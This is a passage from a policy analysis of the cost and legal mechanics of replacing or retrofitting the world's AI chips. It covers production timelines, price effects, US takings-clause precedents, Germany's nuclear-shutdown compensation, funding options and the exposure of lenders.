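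China would have less room to bargain if it insisted on domestic chips. The Ascend 910C costs $26,000 per H100-equivalent, about twice the world average, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei was making only about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year in 2025. At that rate, replacing China's declared stock of 1.1 million would have taken about two years, or more than three with the smuggled chips included. Huawei's output has probably risen since, but so has the stock.

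### How much of the world's output a replacement would use

A replacement programme would also compete with ordinary buyers for new chips. If total capacity triples in a year, the year's output is twice the initial stock, so a full replacement would use half of that output. More generally, if capacity grows by a factor of g, output is g − 1 times the initial stock, and a full replacement would use 1/(g − 1) of it.

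If the stock of AI chips keeps growing at its latest rate, 2.6-fold a year, next year's output would be 80 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 times the current stock. Replacing the current stock would use 63% of that output.

| Growth in capacity | Next year's output, relative to the stock | Share of that output needed | Time if all new chips went to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 2 times | 50% | 7.6 months |
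| 2.6-fold a year | 1.6 times | 63% | 8.7 months |
| 2-fold a year | 1 times | 100% | 12 months |
| Output frozen at the 2026 level | 0.6 times | 167% | 20 months |

The times in the last column are longer than the shares suggest because factories produce less early in a year of growth than they do later. When capacity is growing steadily, a full replacement takes as long as the stock takes to double. If governments let ordinary buyers have half the new chips, a full replacement would take about 14 months.

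These times are minimums, counted from when every factory is making secure chips. Designers would first need several years to develop those chips, and by then there would be more chips to replace. After another two years of growth at the latest rate, buying the replacement chips would cost about four times as much in total as it would now, even if chip prices kept falling as usual.

Production could also turn out faster or slower. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But more factories alone might not be enough to speed up production, because the supply of fast memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chips in late 2025, and three companies make most of it. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, though they aren't statistically significant and may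 only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Owners might need less new capacity than the calculation assumes. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computation, because newer chips have better memory and connections. Owners who mainly run finished models could therefore accept fewer H100-equivalents than they gave up. This would save governments money but leave the world with less capacity for training.

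### What would happen to prices

Buyers are already short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for inference appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If replacing existing chips used 50 million of next year's 80 million H100-equivalents, the world would end the year with 80 million instead of 130 million.

How much the price of computing would rise depends on how strongly customers respond to higher prices. If a 1% price increase cuts demand by 1%, the price would have to rise about 62% to match demand to the smaller supply. If it cuts demand by 2%, the price would have to rise about 27%. These are rough illustrations, since nobody has measured how customers would react to such a sudden change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A 62%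 increase would cost Anthropic about $6 billion more each quarter, unless long contracts protected it.

Higher prices would also raise the cost of the programme. If governments had to pay 27% more for chips and servers, the middle estimate of the replacement cost would rise from $930 billion to about $1.17 trillion. They could reduce the increase by spreading the work over several years or by agreeing a price with the chip designers before announcing the order.

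In a worldwide buyout, the price of chips on the legal market would fall towards zero once owners could no longer use them. Governments would therefore need to set compensation at the price before the announcement, as New Zealand did for guns.

### Learning from earlier overruns

Earlier programmes often cost much more than officials expected. New Zealand's police spent up to 1.9 times their budget for administering the gun buyback. The approved cost of removing telecom equipment from American networks was 2.8 times the first estimate, and destroying America's chemical weapons cost about 24 times the original forecast.

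Applying the first two ratios to the retrofit gives $68 billion to $96 billion. The chemical-weapons ratio gives about $840 billion, nearly as much as replacing the chips, but it is a poor guide because that programme had to build hazardous plants near people who didn't want them, and its original forecast was almost four decades old by the time it finished. A chip retrofit has its own risk of overruns, because it relies on a device that doesn't exist yet.

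For a replacement, officials can check the hardware's market price before they start, so it makes more sense to apply the ratios only to labour, downtime, disposal and inspection, which make up $33 billion of the $930 billion. If those cost 2.8 times as much, the total rises by only about 6%. The hardware cost could still grow if the authorities found more chips than they expected, as telecom replacement costs did partly because more carriers became eligible for payment.

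Underfunding the programme could do more damage than going over budget. The telecom fund could initially pay only 39.5% of approved costs, and most carriers waited almost three years for the rest. The same share of a $930 billion replacement would be $367 billion, so owners would have to find the other $563 billion themselves or keep using their old chips while they waited. Governments would therefore need the full amount before the programme began, or would have to finish replacing some owners' chips before starting on others'.

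### When the US government has to pay

Scher and colleagues suggest acquiring chips under the Takings Clause, which requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes for public use. Whether the government has to pay depends largely on whether it takes the property or only restricts how the owner uses it.

If U.S. officials seized chips, they would almost certainly have to pay for them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to support prices. The Court held that the government must pay for personal property it physically takes, just as it must for land.

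A ban on using the chips would be much cheaper for the government, because owners often lose when they seek compensation for such restrictions. Courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

Two cases from the Second World War show that compensation can depend on whether the government takes possession of the property. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more essential mines. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. But when the government seized a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, it had to compensate the owner, even though the mine kept operating.

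The law also treats land and personal property differently. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court said the government must usually compensate landowners when a regulation removes all of their land's economic value. It added that owners of personal property should be aware that new rules might make it worthless, at least if they can profit from it only by selling it or making it for sale. Most AI chips earn money by running, so their owners could argue that this remark doesn't apply to them.

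### The bump-stock rulings

The closest American precedent for banning chips without paying their owners is the ban on bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In December 2018 the federal firearms agency classified them as machine guns, which most civilians may not own. It gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, and paid no compensation.

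Bump stock owners sued for compensation and lost. In *The Modern Sportsman v. United States* (2019), the Court of Federal Claims reasoned that the government had acted to protect public safety and had not taken the devices for public use. An appeals court reached the same result in 2021 in a related case, *McCutchen v. United States*, but for a narrower reason. Federal law already banned machine guns when the owners bought their bump stocks, so the court held that they had never had a right to keep a device that the agency could validly classify as a machine gun.

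In 2020, another appeals court rejected a claim over Maryland's ban on similar devices, noting that Maryland had not required owners to give the devices to the state or anyone else.

*Garland v. Cargill* (2024) weakened this precedent. The Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns, which removes the basis for the narrower ruling, although the case was not about compensation. The narrower ruling would be of little use against chip owners anyway, because no existing law warned them that owning an AI chip might become illegal. The government would have to rely on the broader public safety argument to defend a ban that cost owners hundreds of billions of dollars. It might win, but a prudent government would still budget for compensation.

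The form of the order could affect whether the government owes chip owners compensation. An order to deliver chips to a federal site would look like a seizure, an order to stop using them would look like the closure of the gold mines, and an order to destroy them would be somewhere in between. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building did not automatically require compensation. But land usually keeps its value during a freeze, whereas the price of new computing capacity roughly halves in 32 months, so a temporary ban of that length would permanently cost chip owners much of their investment.

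Even monitoring could lead to claims for compensation. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property when it made landlords accept small cable-television boxes on their buildings. The Court suggested that the result might differ if the law made landlords install equipment they owned. To reduce this risk, a government could therefore require chip owners to buy and own their monitoring devices. Inspections might also be easier to defend in court if access were a condition of a licence to run a data centre, because the Court distinguished such inspections from ordinary invasions of private property in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021).

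When compensation is due, it normally equals market value and excludes lost business profits. It also usually excludes price rises caused by the government's own demand. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a tugboat owner couldn't claim the extra value created by the government's wartime need for tugs. The same rule should keep a chip shortage caused by the programme from raising the payments.

### How Germany compensated nuclear power companies

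Germany's nuclear shutdown is a useful comparison because the government forced a few large companies to stop using expensive equipment they had bought legally. In 2010 it extended the operating lives of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament reversed the extension and set dates for closing every reactor by the end of 2022.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the shutdown was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the reactors. German law can also require compensation for a restriction on use if it would otherwise burden the owner disproportionately. The court largely upheld the shutdown, but ordered parliament to provide for some investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension and for some of the electricity that companies had been entitled to produce but no longer could.

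In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The settlement also ended an international arbitration case in which Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, had claimed more than €4 billion under an investment treaty. Foreign chip owners might bring similar claims wherever such treaties apply.

A German-style approach to chips would probably cost less than a full buyout. Companies that had bought chips shortly before an unexpected ban would have a strong case for compensation, but the case would be weaker for those that had already earned back their investment or had bought chips after the government announced its plans. Announcing a ban early could therefore reduce compensation, but it would also give owners time to sell or hide their chips.

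### Ways to raise the money

A 10% levy on new chips could raise enough in one year to cover the middle estimate of a retrofit's cost. Companies are likely to have bought about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, worth about $390 billion at the middle price, so the levy would raise about $39 billion. At the same level of sales, it would take 24 years to pay for a replacement. Most of the money would come from the companies that received it, since five of them own 71% of the world's capacity.

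Governments could instead auction permits to make new chips under a production cap or to run large monitored clusters. At $2,000 per H100-equivalent, permits for 30 million would raise $60 billion a year. A spectrum auction helped repay the loan for the American telecom programme, but the government could sell spectrum because it is a public asset. Destroying AI chips would free only electricity connections and buildings, most of which already belong to companies.

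Tax relief would split the cost between owners and the public. Under a law passed in 2025, American companies can generally deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the deduction would cover about $188 billion of the $897 billion for chips and servers if every owner paid American tax, or roughly $136 billion if 72% of the capacity were in the United States. Companies with no taxable profit would get little immediate benefit. A special write-off for the old chips would not help much either, because many owners have already deducted the full cost of those chips.

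If governments paid no compensation, the cost would fall on the chips' owners, who may have little cash to spare. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These companies could still borrow or cut planned purchases. Smaller cloud companies might go bankrupt, and owners who expected no payment would have more reason to hide chips or sell them abroad.

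The retrofit would cost $35 billion, about two weeks of companies' current AI capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year. A replacement would cost nearly a full year's spending. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales 2026) reports a forecast of $4 trillion in AI data-centre spending by 2030, and a replacement would add almost a quarter to that.

Replacing the chips would be a heavy burden on public budgets. Paying for 72% of a replacement would cost the US government about $670 billion, nearly a tenth of its total spending in the 2025 financial year. The same share of a retrofit would cost $25 billion. Either subsidy could easily cause a political dispute, because most of the money would go to some of the world's richest companies.

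### Lenders

Some of the chips also secure loans. CoreWeave, for example, arranged $2.3 billion in such loans in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024. If a borrower stops paying, the lender can normally take the chips and sell them, but a ban on using them would make them nearly worthless.

Suppose a company borrows 80% of the price of a chip and repays the loan evenly over five years. After one year, it owes 64% of the original price. The price of new capacity falls by about a quarter in that year, so a used chip worth 80% of a new one would sell for about 61% of the original price. Full compensation at market value would almost repay the lender and leave the owner with nothing. If the government paid only 39.5% of the chip's value, as it initially did with telecom costs, the lender would receive 24% of the original price and still be owed 40%.

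Lenders often rely on rental contracts as well as chips. If an order made the service illegal, a customer might be able to stop paying, and the borrower could lose its income and its collateral at the same time. Losses could then spread to investors who never bought chips.

A lender may have its own claim to compensation. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had a legal claim on unfinished navy boats because the builder hadn't paid them. When the government took the boats, the suppliers could no longer enforce their claim, and the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate them. A chip programme would need to record each loan before paying anyone, or it could pay an owner and then face a second claim from the owner's bank.
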